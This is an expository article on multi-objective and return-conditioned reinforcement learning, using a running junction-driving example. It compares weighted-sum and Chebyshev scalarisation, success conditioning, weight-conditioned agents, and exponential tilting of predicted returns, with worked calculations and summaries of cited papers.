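On the two-lever problem, with 1,000 logged pulls, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible score, while return conditioning did not favor either lever at any setting. On FrozenLake, a small grid world where the agent sometimes slips sideways, each setting had 100 logged runs. Dichotomy of Control and the Decision Transformer performed similarly there when 30% of the logged actions were random. At 70%, the Decision Transformer was little better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. Dichotomy of Control also generally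 beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise but, like the Decision Transformer, it can't combine good parts of different runs.

Yang and colleagues also dispute Paster and colleagues' theory. For example, a group might contain the runs left-left and right-right from two successive choices between left and right. A policy that sees only the current state and the group label makes each choice at random, so half of its runs are left-right or right-left, which belong to another group. But this objection doesn't apply to a policy that remembers its first choice, and Paster and colleagues state their theorem for policies that see the whole history.

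### Planning for bad luck in traffic

In driving, the worst case may matter as well as the average. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between an action that returns 10 or −10 with equal probability and one that returns 6 or 4. A request for 10 always selects the first, although the second is better on average and in the worst case. The paper's method trains one model of the car's behaviour and another of how traffic may respond, then selects the behaviour with the best worst-case outcome. With safety as the score, this rule would choose Detour at the busy road.

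*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) keeps return conditioning but truncates the returns so that they depend less on what other road users do later. The method also estimates uncertainty during the drive so that the car can act more cautiously.

### What conditioning on success guarantees

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) offers a narrower defense of the method. It proves that copying the actions from successful runs never lowers the probability of success, even when chance affects the outcome. The improvement depends on how much success rates differ between actions. For a single decision, the relative gain equals the variance of those success rates divided by the square of their mean.

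In the driving example, success means arriving safely and on time. Go succeeds 90% of the time and Detour 50%. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, so the success rate should rise by (20/70)², or 8.2%, from 70% to 75.7%. The policy that chooses Go 64% of the time achieves exactly this, but its collision rate rises from 5% to 6.4%. The guarantee applies to the requested combination, and the policy can improve on that while getting worse on one of the objectives.

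The definition of success must also match what the user cares about. Russo simulates 100 actions, one with a reliable average reward of 0.9 and 99 with volatile rewards that average 0.5. Counting only rewards above a moderately high threshold as successes helps, because the reliable action exceeds it more often than the volatile ones do. If the threshold is too high, however, only the volatile actions exceed it regularly, and the resulting policy performs worse than the original. Requesting very high values on several objectives at once carries a similar risk.

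In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) study repeated updates, in which each new policy supplies the runs for the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the process converges to the best policy that uses only actions from the original data. In the driving example, the probability of Go rises from 64% after one round to 76% after two and 95% after five. The success rate approaches 90%, but the collision rate approaches 10%. This result suits a user who cares only about the combination, but not one who puts safety first.

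*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, 2025) examines how sensitive these methods are to small amounts of chance, giving explicit estimates of how policies and their values depend on the environment's transition probabilities.

### Repairs with more than one objective

Paster et al. and Yang et al. tested their repairs with a single return. The multi-objective robot results in the previous section don't show how well conditioning on several returns works when outcomes depend on chance, because locomotion simulators of this kind are deterministic or nearly so.

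Some multi-objective methods have been applied to problems involving chance without these repairs. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* applies Pareto Conditioned Networks to both a deterministic and a random version of a Belgian epidemic model. The objectives are to limit infections or hospital admissions and to limit the social contacts that people miss. The network still conditions on the returns of individual runs, although much of the randomness probably averages out across a whole country. MOGCSL, the recommendation method described earlier, can't use its log to learn when a request fails, so it would predict that a request for a safe, punctual arrival always succeeds, when the true rate is 75.7%.

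Conditioning on averages could be extended to several objectives by calculating one average for each. Go would have an on-time rate of 100% and a collision-free rate of 90%, and Detour would have 50% and 100%. A request for Detour's averages would then select Detour every time, and the user could see how much the extra safety lowers the on-time rate.

However, as with the coin-tossing car at the junction, separate averages don't show how often a single run meets both objectives. A user who needs both in the same run would have to add that combination as a separate objective.

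## What weighted sums can and cannot reach

Every set of preference weights has at least one best possible outcome, so a user can't request something impossible by choosing weights. But some possible outcomes aren't the best under any weights, so a user who steers by weights alone can't select them. How much this matters depends on whether the user cares about single runs or averages over many runs.

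### Why no weighting selects Creep

Linear scalarisation turns a vector return into one number by multiplying each objective's return by its weight and adding the results. With a weight of w on safety and 1 − w on progress, a run scores

w × safety + (1 − w) × progress

At the junction, Wait scores 10w, Rush scores 10(1 − w), and Creep scores 4 whatever the weight. Since either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, Wait or Rush always scores at least 5, so Creep never has the highest score.

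A chart with safety on one axis and progress on the other shows why. Runs with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The best run is on the line farthest out that still touches a run. That line always touches Wait, Rush or both, but never Creep, because Creep lies below the straight line between Wait and Rush, which has its midpoint at (5, 5).

The same argument works for any number of objectives. If a mixture (an average of several outcomes) beats an outcome p on every objective, it has a higher weighted score than p under any weights. The mixture's score is the average of its parts' scores, so at least one part scores as high as the mixture or higher. That part outscores p, so no weights select p.

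Conversely, if no mixture beats p on every objective, a line through p (a plane with three objectives) separates the mixtures from everything better than p. The slope of that line gives weights under which nothing outscores p. An outcome on the Pareto front is therefore supported exactly when no mixture beats it on every objective.

Recording progress in units a hundred times smaller would change the weight at which the preferred policy switches from Rush to Wait, but still no weight would select Creep. Raising Creep's return to (4.9, 4.9) would not be enough to change this, but with a return of (6, 6) it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

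### Why random policies fill the dent

The dent disappears if policies can act at random and only average returns count. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove that for problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, the achievable average returns form a convex set, which means that every point on the straight line between two achievable averages is also achievable. Researchers had long believed that the set could have an irregular shape.

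One proof, which Lu and colleagues trace to older work on constrained decision problems, counts how often a policy does each thing. Let x(s, a) be the average number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Its expected return is then

Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the reward vector and the sum runs over all states and actions. The expected return is therefore linear in these counts. The counts must also balance, because visits to a state can only come from starting there or arriving from another step:

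Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × x(s, a)

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in state s′, γ is the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. These equations are linear too, so if two sets of counts satisfy them, their average does as well. A policy can produce the averaged counts by choosing each action in proportion to its averaged count in the current state. For example, suppose one policy reaches a state nine times and always brakes there, while another reaches it once and never brakes there. The policy that produces the average of their counts brakes there 90% of the time.

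Every point on the Pareto front of average returns is therefore supported. A point in a dent would lie below a line of achievable averages, and one of those averages would dominate it. At the junction, the coin-tossing car's average of (5, 5) dominates Creep, even though none of the car's individual drives is a compromise.

The gap between averages and single runs narrows when a run contains many small choices. If a drive passed through 100 such junctions and the car tossed a coin at each, its total would average (500, 500), with a standard deviation of 50 on each objective. The car would still rush through about 50 junctions per drive, which a passenger may not accept.

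### Why a weight slider can still jump

The theorem guarantees that every point on the front is optimal for some weights, but many other points may be optimal for the same weights. At the junction, the best policy always waits when w is above 0.5 and always rushes when it is below. Moving a slider from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore switches the car from always rushing to always waiting. At exactly 0.5, waiting, rushing and every random mixture of the two score 5, so training a policy to maximize the score does not favor an even mixture.

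An example from Lu and colleagues shows the same effect over many steps. It has two states and two actions, A and B, and the next state is equally likely to be either of the two states whatever the action. The table gives the average returns of the four deterministic policies, calculated from the example's rewards and starting in the first state.

| Action in first state | Action in second state | Average return | Weight on first objective that selects it |
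|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | (4, 8.5) | Below 0.17 |
| A | A | (6.5, 8) | 0.17 to 0.5 |
| B | A | (12.5, 2) | Above 0.5 |
| B | B | (10, 2.5) | None |

As the weight rises from 0 to 1, the best policy changes only twice. The compromises between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) are optimal only when the weight is exactly 0.5, and even a slight error in the weight leads to one of those two endpoints instead. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also favour policies that don't randomise, because at least one such policy is always optimal for a single reward.

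To make the policy change gradually as the weights change, Lu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to every reward, equal to a constant α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. For a single decision, the best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(score/α). With α = 1 and equal weights, the car at the junction waits 42% of the time, rushes 42% and creeps 16%. When the weight on safety rises to 0.6, the car waits 79% of the time, whereas without the bonus it would always wait. Exponential tilting, covered in the next section, acts as a similar soft weighted sum.

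The bonus makes the slider's effect gradual, but it doesn't make the car creep on request. Creep never has the highest score under any weights, so it is never the most likely action. A large α also makes the policy more random than the user's objectives justify. Lu and colleagues found that raising α made training more stable on a simulated hopping robot, but that performance fell at their highest setting, 0.8.

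### Agents that take weights as an input

CAPQL, the algorithm Lu and colleagues built around this bonus, trains one policy that receives the weights as an input. In tests on four simulated robots, it consistently beat two earlier weight-conditioned methods. However, some of the competing methods could choose among only five values for each motor, while CAPQL could choose any value. The tests also used only weights fairly close to equal. With two objectives, each weight would range from about 0.29 to 0.71, which leaves out users with strong preferences.

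A different design generates a separate policy network for each set of weights, instead of storing a finished policy for each compromise. In *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) train one network to output all the parameters of another. They restrict the output to a ten-dimensional slice of the parameter space, so that policies for similar weights have similar parameters. Across seven robot tasks, they report that their method had the best overall performance and the fewest trained parameters, although a rival method did better on the swimming robot.

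They cite the theorem of Lu and colleagues to justify using weighted sums. But the theorem covers finite problems in which every random policy is available, whereas a robot has continuous states and actions, and a network can represent only some policies. Convexity is therefore an assumption in their setting.

A weight-conditioned agent can also miss supported points because of how it learns. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) traces one such failure to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. To avoid large jumps, PPO uses a rule called clipping, which stops pushing an action's probability once it has moved far enough in the favoured direction.

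Suppose an action was better than expected by 1 on one objective and worse by 0.9 on the other. With equal weights, the combined signal is +0.05. If the action's probability has already risen to PPO's clipping limit, clipping removes this signal and the policy learns nothing from the step. D³PO, the method of Ambadkar and colleagues, applies the clipping rule to each objective separately and adds the weights afterwards. Clipping then removes the positive signal but leaves the negative one, which is weighted to −0.45, so the policy learns to take the action less often.

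D³PO also penalises a policy unless its behaviour changes in proportion to the change in weights. The penalty is meant to stop the network from ignoring the weights, but the best policy doesn't always change with them. At the junction, the best policy is to wait at weights of both 0.6 and 0.8, but the penalty would still push the car to behave differently. Ambadkar and colleagues expect the reward to outweigh the penalty in such cases.

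On a simulated humanoid task with speed and energy use as competing objectives, D³PO achieved a hypervolume of 4.03 × 10⁵, compared with 2.08 × 10⁵ for the best of five other methods. The gap was smaller on a two-objective hopping robot, where D³PO achieved 1.35 × 10⁵, compared with 1.20 × 10⁵. In shorter training runs on the humanoid, removing either the separate clipping or the behaviour penalty made the policy settle on the same trade-off whatever the weights.

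The training budget probably explains part of D³PO's lead. Ambadkar and colleagues trained every method for 5 million steps, and PGMORL, the algorithm behind the D4MORL data, scored zero on the humanoid task. Shu and colleagues trained PGMORL for 120 million steps on an older version of the same task. The 5-million-step results show that D³PO learns quickly, but not how the methods would compare after long training.

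### Where the dent returns

The theorem no longer applies if the policy can't randomise. In the table above, none of the four policies dominates (10, 2.5), so it is on the front when only those policies are compared, but no weight selects it. Randomly mixing the policies in the second and third rows could average (10, 4.5), so (10, 2.5) is off the front once randomness is allowed.

Ambadkar and colleagues accept that average returns form a convex set, but warn that their method would find only the extremes in Deep Sea Treasure, the grid world with the inward-curving front. The two claims are compatible because the front includes only policies that always send the submarine to the same treasure. If the submarine could choose its destination at random, its average return could lie anywhere on the line between the extremes and beat the compromises in the middle.

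The dent also returns when the user judges each run separately. Suppose the score is the lower of safety and progress. If we average the returns before scoring, the coin-tossing car gets (5, 5) and scores 5, which beats Creep's 4. If we score each drive before averaging, it scores 0, because every drive gets zero on one objective. The order makes no difference with a weighted sum, since the weighted sum of the averages equals the average of the weighted sums. Weights therefore can't express a passenger's requirement of at least 4 on each objective in every drive.

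Some policies can randomise only in a limited way. Many robot controllers, including those of Shu and colleagues, draw actions from a normal distribution, which has a single peak. If the action at the junction were a speed, such a policy couldn't split its choices evenly between stopping and driving fast. Centring the distribution between the two would mostly produce medium speeds, whose returns could be much worse than the average of the returns from stopping and driving fast.

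Gaps in the data can create a dent that the true front doesn't have. Suppose a skilled driver could edge through the junction with a return of (6, 6), but no such drive is in the log. Creep would then be on the front of logged runs and in a dent, although the true front includes the better drive and weights could select it. Limited data alone don't rule out mixing, because a policy can still choose at random between logged actions. But a method that reproduces one logged run per request can reach only the returns in the log, so its front has the same dents.

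### Measuring the distance from an ideal outcome

Chebyshev scalarisation can select points in a dent. It starts from an ideal point that combines the best value on every objective, which at the junction is (10, 10). It then multiplies each objective's shortfall from the ideal by its weight and scores the run by the largest result, so lower scores are better:

max( w × (10 − safety), (1 − w) × (10 − progress) )

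With equal weights, Wait and Rush each score 5, because each falls 10 short on one objective. Creep falls 6 short on both and wins with the lowest score, 3. It wins for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

If outcomes are scored by their largest weighted shortfall from the ideal, any point on the front can have the lowest score under suitable weights. When each objective's weight is inversely proportional to the point's shortfall on that objective, the weighted shortfalls are all equal. Another outcome can then score lower only if it is closer to the ideal on every objective, but it would then dominate the point, which is impossible for a point on the front. The argument requires every shortfall to be above zero, so methods usually place the ideal slightly beyond the best values.

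On a chart, outcomes with equal Chebyshev scores form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and the corner can reach into a dent. But Creep wins only if the formula scores each drive separately or the policy can't randomise. Otherwise, the coin-tossing car averages (5, 5) and scores 2.5, which is better than Creep's 3.

The largest shortfall is awkward for training because small changes in the other objectives have no effect on it. Smooth Chebyshev scalarisation replaces it with

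μ × log( exp(d₁/μ) + exp(d₂/μ) )

where d₁ and d₂ are the weighted shortfalls and μ sets the amount of smoothing. With equal weights and μ = 1, Creep scores 3.69 and the others 5.01, so Creep still wins. With μ = 10, Creep scores 9.93 and the others 9.74, so it loses. Heavy smoothing makes the formula behave like a weighted sum and closes off the dent again.

### Why non-linear scores are harder to learn

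Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the next step plus the value of the state that follows. This works for weighted sums because weighting the total returns gives the same result as weighting the rewards at each step and adding them up. Non-linear scores could reach the whole front, but Shu and colleagues give their lack of this property as a reason to avoid them.

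Suppose a car passes through two junctions like the one in the example, and the user scores the drive by the lower of its total safety and total progress. If the car waited at the first junction, its total so far is (10, 0). Rushing at the second brings the total to (10, 10), which scores 10, while waiting again brings it to (20, 0), which scores 0. If the car rushed at the first junction, it should wait at the second. The second junction looks the same in both cases, so a policy that sees only the current state can't make the right choice in both. With a weighted sum, the earlier reward adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice.

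If its policy can depend on the rewards received so far, the car can alternate and get (10, 10) on every drive without randomising, which is better than the (8, 8) it gets by creeping twice.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) extends the Bellman equation to include the time and the rewards collected so far. Its algorithm finds an approximately optimal policy when the score is a smooth function of a single run's return. But the extra information makes the problem larger. If each of three objectives has 100 possible totals, there are a million possible combinations of totals for each state and time.

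Return-conditioned policies already receive this information, because the program subtracts the collected rewards from the target. A car with a target of (10, 10) that waits at the first junction has (0, 10) left to collect. Given that remaining target, it should rush at the second junction if the log contains drives in which the car did so.

Some non-linear scores are easier to optimise when they apply to averages. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) maximises a policy's lowest average return by searching over weights. For each set of weights, it finds the highest achievable weighted return, then chooses the weights that minimise this value. At the junction, the value is the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w), which reaches its minimum of 5 at w = 0.5. This matches the coin-tossing car's average of (5, 5). The function is convex, so the search can't get stuck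 at a false minimum. The method still doesn't select Creep, because it optimises average returns.

Ambadkar and colleagues tried several non-linear scores in PPO and abandoned them all:

- A smooth maximum, similar to the smooth Chebyshev formula, was meant to concentrate training on the objective that was doing worst. With strong emphasis, the updates became too large for the clipping rule to control. With weak emphasis, the method behaved like a weighted sum.
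- Another version added the gap between the predicted return and the return of a good stored policy. This gap is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't help the policy choose between them.
- A version based on bargaining theory gave each objective a weight inversely proportional to its margin above a worst-case value. This magnifies small errors. If the true margin is 0.5 and the network estimates 0.1, the weight is five times too large.
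- A hybrid used non-linear scores only where the clipping rule was inactive, but the weights then changed abruptly during training.

They describe these failures without giving scores, so it's hard to judge how close any version came to working. Their explanation also applies only to changes inside PPO's update rule, so it doesn't cover putting the non-linear score in the reward, which leaves that rule intact.

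### Results on fronts with dents

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this second approach in *GraphAllocBench*. They train a weight-conditioned policy with PPO and a smooth Chebyshev reward on simulated city planning, where the agent divides resources such as water and labour among competing demands. The objectives measure the allocation after each step, so a non-linear reward per step is easier to justify than it would be for a total accumulated over a whole drive.

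The policy still had difficulty on fronts with dents and gaps. In one problem, an objective gives no reward until production exceeds five units. The policy often produced too little to get any, which used up resources that could have served the other objective. Jiang and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to the jumps in reward, because a small change in the weights may require a large change in the allocation. They mainly compare complete algorithms, so the results don't isolate the effect of the Chebyshev formula.

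They also measure whether raising an objective's weight raises its outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a problem with 100 resources and 100 demands, replacing a plain network with one designed for graphs raised the hypervolume from 7.9 million to 33.7 million but lowered this ordering score from 0.82 to 0.54. As with FP2 on the hopping robot, the policy reached better outcomes but was less reliable at matching them to the user's preferences.

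Shah and Jeewa (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*. They trained linear and Chebyshev versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the future return of each action, with 11 evenly spaced sets of weights. They also trained Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and keeps a set of undominated returns for each action. The table shows the results on Deep Sea Treasure, averaged over ten trials.

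| Method | Points found | Hypervolume | Distance from true front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.66 | 4.123 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 | 3.611 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 0.137 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 | 0 |

The linear version found only the two extremes, as expected from the geometry. Missing the solutions between them barely reduced hypervolume, which was still 97% of the maximum. Hypervolume was similarly insensitive for the Radial Algorithm on the same task.

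The Chebyshev version found just one more point, although the formula can in principle select all ten. The eleven sets of weights may not include one for every point, and several may lead to the same point. The algorithm also applies the formula to estimated future returns at each step, so it has the problem with the Bellman equation. Shah and Jeewa report that both weighted versions found some compromises during training and later lost them.

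The ranking reversed in Four-Room, a grid world where the agent collects three kinds of object. The linear version reached a hypervolume of 71.38, against 49 for the Chebyshev version. It also found more compromises, though the counts are 14 and 11 in the paper's text and 12 and 9 in its results table. The true front is unknown, so it isn't clear how many compromises either version missed. Pareto Q-learning couldn't run on this task because its tables would have been too large.

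### Whether target returns escape the limit

A target return can specify an unsupported point directly. At the junction, a request for (4, 4) leads to Creep even though other runs have higher weighted scores. Pareto Conditioned Networks found all ten points of Deep Sea Treasure in its best run, which shows that this can work in practice.

But the log must contain the point. Suppose earlier drivers had all maximised some weighted sum of safety and progress. None would have crept, so the log would hold only Wait and Rush, and a request for (4, 4) would match no run. A policy trained on that log would then have the same limit as the weighted sums. Pareto Conditioned Networks avoids this by gathering its own runs and keeping the undominated ones, including those in a dent in the front.

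Target returns also can't express some preferences about averages. A company with many cars might prefer the coin-tossing policy's average of (5, 5) to Creep, but it can't request (5, 5) as a target because no single run has that return. To get that average, it would have to choose at random between the targets (10, 0) and (0, 10) before each drive. An explicit limit, such as a minimum safety score, is another way to ask for a compromise, and a later section covers it.

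Experiments on D4MORL can't show whether target returns reach more compromises than weights do. Ambadkar and colleagues note that PGMORL, which produced the benchmark's runs, trains each policy on a weighted sum. This training favors supported points. Some runs may have landed in dents because of imperfect training, chance or the noise in the amateur data, but the benchmark doesn't identify them. That fits the HalfCheetah result described earlier, where replacing the vector target with its weighted sum made almost no difference once the network also received the weights.

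The fronts in the robot tasks may also have few dents. In several of Ambadkar and colleagues' tasks, the energy penalty grows with the square of the motor commands. Steady, moderate effort is therefore penalized less than alternating between full effort and none, which tends to make the front bulge outwards. A log from Deep Sea Treasure would be a better test, because researchers could add or remove runs to the middle treasures and check which ones each kind of policy can still reach.

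## Tilting predicted returns, together or one by one

Exponential tilting shifts the odds among the predicted returns before the program draws one as the target. A single coefficient controls the shift when there is one objective. When there are several, the program can tilt their returns together or one at a time, and the results can differ greatly if the objectives conflict.

Where no paper is named, the proofs and figures below are original calculations, not published results.

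### Tilting one return

The network first predicts p(G | s), the probability of each return-to-go G from the current state s. The program multiplies each probability by exp(kG), where k is the tilt coefficient, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

pₖ(G | s) = p(G | s) × exp(kG) / Z(s)

Here Z(s) is the sum of p(G | s) × exp(kG) over all returns G. The program then draws a target return G from this tilted distribution and an action from the policy p(a | s, G).

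At the junction, tilting only the safety return has the following effect.

| Tilt coefficient for safety | Wait | Creep | Rush | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 4% | 6% | 90% | 0.7 |
| 0 (imitation) | 45% | 10% | 45% | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 8% | 25% | 7.0 |
| 0.3 | 92% | 3% | 5% | 9.3 |

Tilting leaves a predicted probability of zero at zero, whatever the coefficient. So if the prediction is accurate, the program never requests a return that the log doesn't contain.

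In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) used this method to play 41 Atari games with one network. Their log came from agents at every stage of learning, so plain imitation would also have copied beginners. The network predicts the return before the action, in whole-number bins from −20 to 100, and the program tilts the prediction at every step. Lee and colleagues justify the exponential by assuming that exp(kG) is proportional to the chance that play with return G is expert play. Their setting corresponds to k = 10/120, or about 0.08 per point, which multiplies the odds of the highest bin over the lowest by about 22,000. The agent reached 126% of human performance on a trimmed average across games, compared with 101% for the logged play. They had the resources to train only one copy.

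At about the same time, Piché, Pardiñas and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Offline Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning*, applied the same tilt to robot control. One of their networks models the action and the return together, as p(a, G | s), and another predicts the return first and then the action. They illustrate the tilt's effect with a room that has a goal in each corner, worth −1, −0.25, 0.5 and 1. The logged trajectories reach each goal equally often. Without a tilt the agent does the same, and with a strong positive tilt it heads for the best goal from most of the room. Drawing from the tilted distribution would select that goal 80% of the time at k = 3 and 92% at k = 5.

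However, Piché and colleagues' program searches for the return with the highest tilted probability instead of drawing one at random. This suits an agent that only needs to do well, but it makes the coefficient a cruder control. At the junction, Wait and Rush are equally common, so the program would always select Wait with a positive safety coefficient and Rush with a negative one.

The right value of k depends on the scale of the return. A coefficient of 0.3 on the junction's scale of 0 to 10 has the same effect as 3 on a scale of 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues therefore divide by the range of returns, and Piché and colleagues rescale returns to lie between −1 and 1. Even after rescaling, the best value varies by task. On a door task with a simulated robot hand, Piché and colleagues' joint network scored 6.3 at k = 1 and 13.0 at the best value they found.

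### Why the weights are exponential

Kumar and colleagues had already derived the exponential form in 2019 by looking for the distribution over runs with the highest average return among all those within a fixed distance of the logged distribution. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio between the new probabilities and the old. The solution multiplies the logged probability of each run by exp(G/β), where β is the penalty per unit of divergence. Setting k = 1/β gives the tilt above. The tilted distribution is therefore the closest to the logged one among all distributions with the same average return.

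The solution also keeps the probability of each run given its return the same as in the log and changes only the distribution of returns, so the policy needs no retraining when the user changes k. Earlier methods put the exponential weights into the training loss, which fixes k before training starts.

In practice, Kumar and colleagues replaced the tilted distribution with a normal distribution and set its mean and spread from a soft maximum of the returns collected so far. When they evaluated a finished agent, they always requested a return one standard deviation above the mean.

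### Tilting again at every step

Kumar and colleagues tilt whole runs, while Lee and colleagues draw a new return before every action. If the environment is deterministic, the two procedures produce the same runs with the same probabilities.

To see why, take the probability q(a | s) that the program chooses action a in state s. It adds up the probability of each tilted return times the probability of the action given that return:

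q(a | s) = Σ p(G | s) × exp(kG) × p(a | s, G) / Z(s)

By Bayes' rule, p(G | s) × p(a | s, G) equals p(a | s) × p(G | s, a). The sum therefore becomes

q(a | s) = p(a | s) × E[exp(kG) | s, a] / Z(s)

where E is the average over logged runs that took action a in state s. If the action always gives reward r and leads to state s′, the return is r plus the return-to-go from s′. The average of exp(kG) is then exp(kr) × Z(s′), so

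q(a | s) = p(a | s) × exp(kr) × Z(s′) / Z(s)

Multiplying this over all the steps of a run gives the run's probability. Each Z(s′) cancels with the Z in the next step's denominator, and Z equals 1 when the run is over. Only the first denominator remains:

q(run) = p(run) × exp(kG) / Z(s₁)

This is the logged probability of the run, tilted by its total return. The proof assumes accurate networks, and s must include everything that influenced the logged actions. For example, if the log includes both cautious and hasty drivers, s may need to include the recent history so that the network can distinguish between them. With a discount factor γ, the program must also multiply k by γ after each step.

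Drawing a new return at every step also keeps the target from becoming unreachable when a run goes badly, because each return is predicted from the current state.

The cancellation fails when outcomes depend on chance. The program can tilt its own actions but not the behaviour of other drivers, and E[exp(kG) | s, a] gives lucky results a large weight. A stronger tilt towards high returns can therefore make the actual returns worse. Suppose the gamble from the earlier example, which returns 10 or −10, and the steady action, which returns 6 or 4, are equally common in the log. At k = 0.1, the program chooses the steady action 52% of the time. At k = 0.3, it chooses the gamble 68% of the time, and the average return falls to 1.6, below the 2.5 of plain imitation.

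### Errors in the predicted returns

Tilting also magnifies mistakes in the prediction. Suppose the best run in a game scores 20, but the network wrongly assigns a probability of 0.1% to a return of 100 and nearly all the rest to 20. With the setting of Lee and colleagues, the tilt raises the odds of 100 relative to 20 by a factor of about 790. The program would then request the impossible return 44% of the time.

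Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, examine this problem in the Atari agent. The agent uses the same upper limit of 100 for every game, although many games have no logged run that reaches it. The probability that a run is expert play doesn't always rise exponentially with its return, and in Amidar it looks more like a bell curve. The network's predicted returns can also differ from the logged ones, and in Breakout they tend to be lower.

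Tatematsu and Wachi replace the exponential with the share of runs at each return that the data set labels as expert. They also blend the predicted distribution with the frequencies in the log, giving the log more weight when the two disagree. They report better play in many games without retraining the network. But this change removes the adjustable coefficient, so the method suits an agent that should always play well, but not a simulator that also needs bad drivers.

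### Tilting several returns together

A joint tilt applies one coefficient per objective to the joint distribution of returns. For safety G₁ and progress G₂, the program multiplies the probability of each pair by

exp(k₁G₁ + k₂G₂)

and rescales. The proof for repeated tilting carries over, with k₁G₁ + k₂G₂ in place of kG.

The exponent, k₁G₁ + k₂G₂, is a weighted sum of the two returns. If neither coefficient is negative and at least one is positive, we can define K = k₁ + k₂ and w = k₁/K. The factor becomes exp(K × (wG₁ + (1 − w)G₂)), where w sets the preference weights and K sets how strongly the tilt follows them. As K grows with w fixed, the probability concentrates on the outcomes with the highest weighted sum.

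With both coefficients at 0.3, the factor is exp(3) for Wait and Rush and exp(2.4) for Creep. The program multiplies these factors by the logged shares and rescales, so it chooses Wait 47% of the time, Creep 6% and Rush 47%. The entropy bonus of Lu and colleagues uses the same exponentials but starts from equal shares for all actions. With equal weights and α = 1, which corresponds to coefficients of 0.5, the entropy bonus gave Creep 16%. A joint tilt with those coefficients gives Creep only 4%, because few logged drivers crept.

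Like the weighted sum, the joint tilt disfavors compromises in a dent. For any fixed K, Creep's share is largest when the coefficients are equal, and the odds of Creep against the other two runs are then exp(−K)/9. So no pair of positive coefficients can raise Creep above its logged share of 10%. A rare compromise of this kind becomes rarer as the tilt grows but never disappears completely, whereas a strict weighted sum excludes it. If most logged drivers had crept, a mild tilt would still usually produce Creep.

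Negative coefficients can select Creep. With both at −1, the program creeps 45% of the time, because Creep has the lowest total of the three runs. This isn't a practical way to request a compromise, because if even 1% of the logged drives had scored zero on both objectives, the same setting would select those drives almost every time.

### How one coefficient affects the other return

Under a joint tilt, raising the safety coefficient can change progress even if the progress coefficient stays the same. The average progress of the requested returns is

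m₂ = Σ p(G₁, G₂ | s) × G₂ × exp(k₁G₁ + k₂G₂) / Σ p(G₁, G₂ | s) × exp(k₁G₁ + k₂G₂)

Differentiating this with respect to k₁ by the quotient rule gives

∂m₂/∂k₁ = E[G₁G₂] − E[G₁] × E[G₂]

where the averages use the current tilted distribution. The right-hand side is the covariance of safety and progress. It is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. In general, raising coefficient i changes the mean of return j at a rate equal to their covariance. A small increase in the safety coefficient therefore lowers average progress exactly when safety and progress are negatively correlated under the current tilt.

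For a return's own coefficient, the covariance becomes the variance, which is never negative. Raising the safety coefficient therefore never lowers the average safety of the requests.

Without a tilt, each return at the junction has a variance of 22.6, and the covariance between them is −22.4. Raising the safety coefficient from 0 to 0.01 increases average safety by about 0.23 and lowers average progress by about 0.22, so the trade is almost one for one.

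The sign of the covariance can change as the tilt grows. Suppose half of the drives in another log failed, with a return of (0, 0), while a quarter were careful, with (10, 6), and a quarter were brisk, with (6, 10). The covariance starts at +14, because both returns are high in good drives and low in failed ones. At first, raising the safety coefficient also improves progress, because it makes failures less likely. But with both coefficients at 0.3, failures make up less than 1% of the requests and the covariance is −3.4. Raising the safety coefficient further then lowers progress, because it mostly favors careful drives over brisk ones. With equal coefficients, the covariance changes sign at about 0.17.

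A user who tests only small adjustments on this log might conclude that safety and progress don't conflict. The correlation in the whole log could mislead them in the same way, because it may mostly reflect the difference between good and bad drivers.

### Tilting each return separately

A simpler design predicts each return separately. The program draws a safety return from the tilted safety distribution, independently draws a progress return from the tilted progress distribution, and combines the two into one target for the policy. Rowe and colleagues use these separate tilts in their traffic simulator, which the next section covers.

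Tilting each return separately gives the same result as the joint tilt if the returns are independent given the state, meaning that p(G₁, G₂ | s) = p(G₁ | s) × p(G₂ | s). The joint tilt multiplies this by exp(k₁G₁ + k₂G₂), which equals exp(k₁G₁) × exp(k₂G₂). The product therefore splits into a factor for safety and a factor for progress, and so does the total used for rescaling. After rescaling, each factor is the corresponding separate tilt, so both methods condition the policy on the same return vectors with the same probabilities, and the policy behaves the same way.

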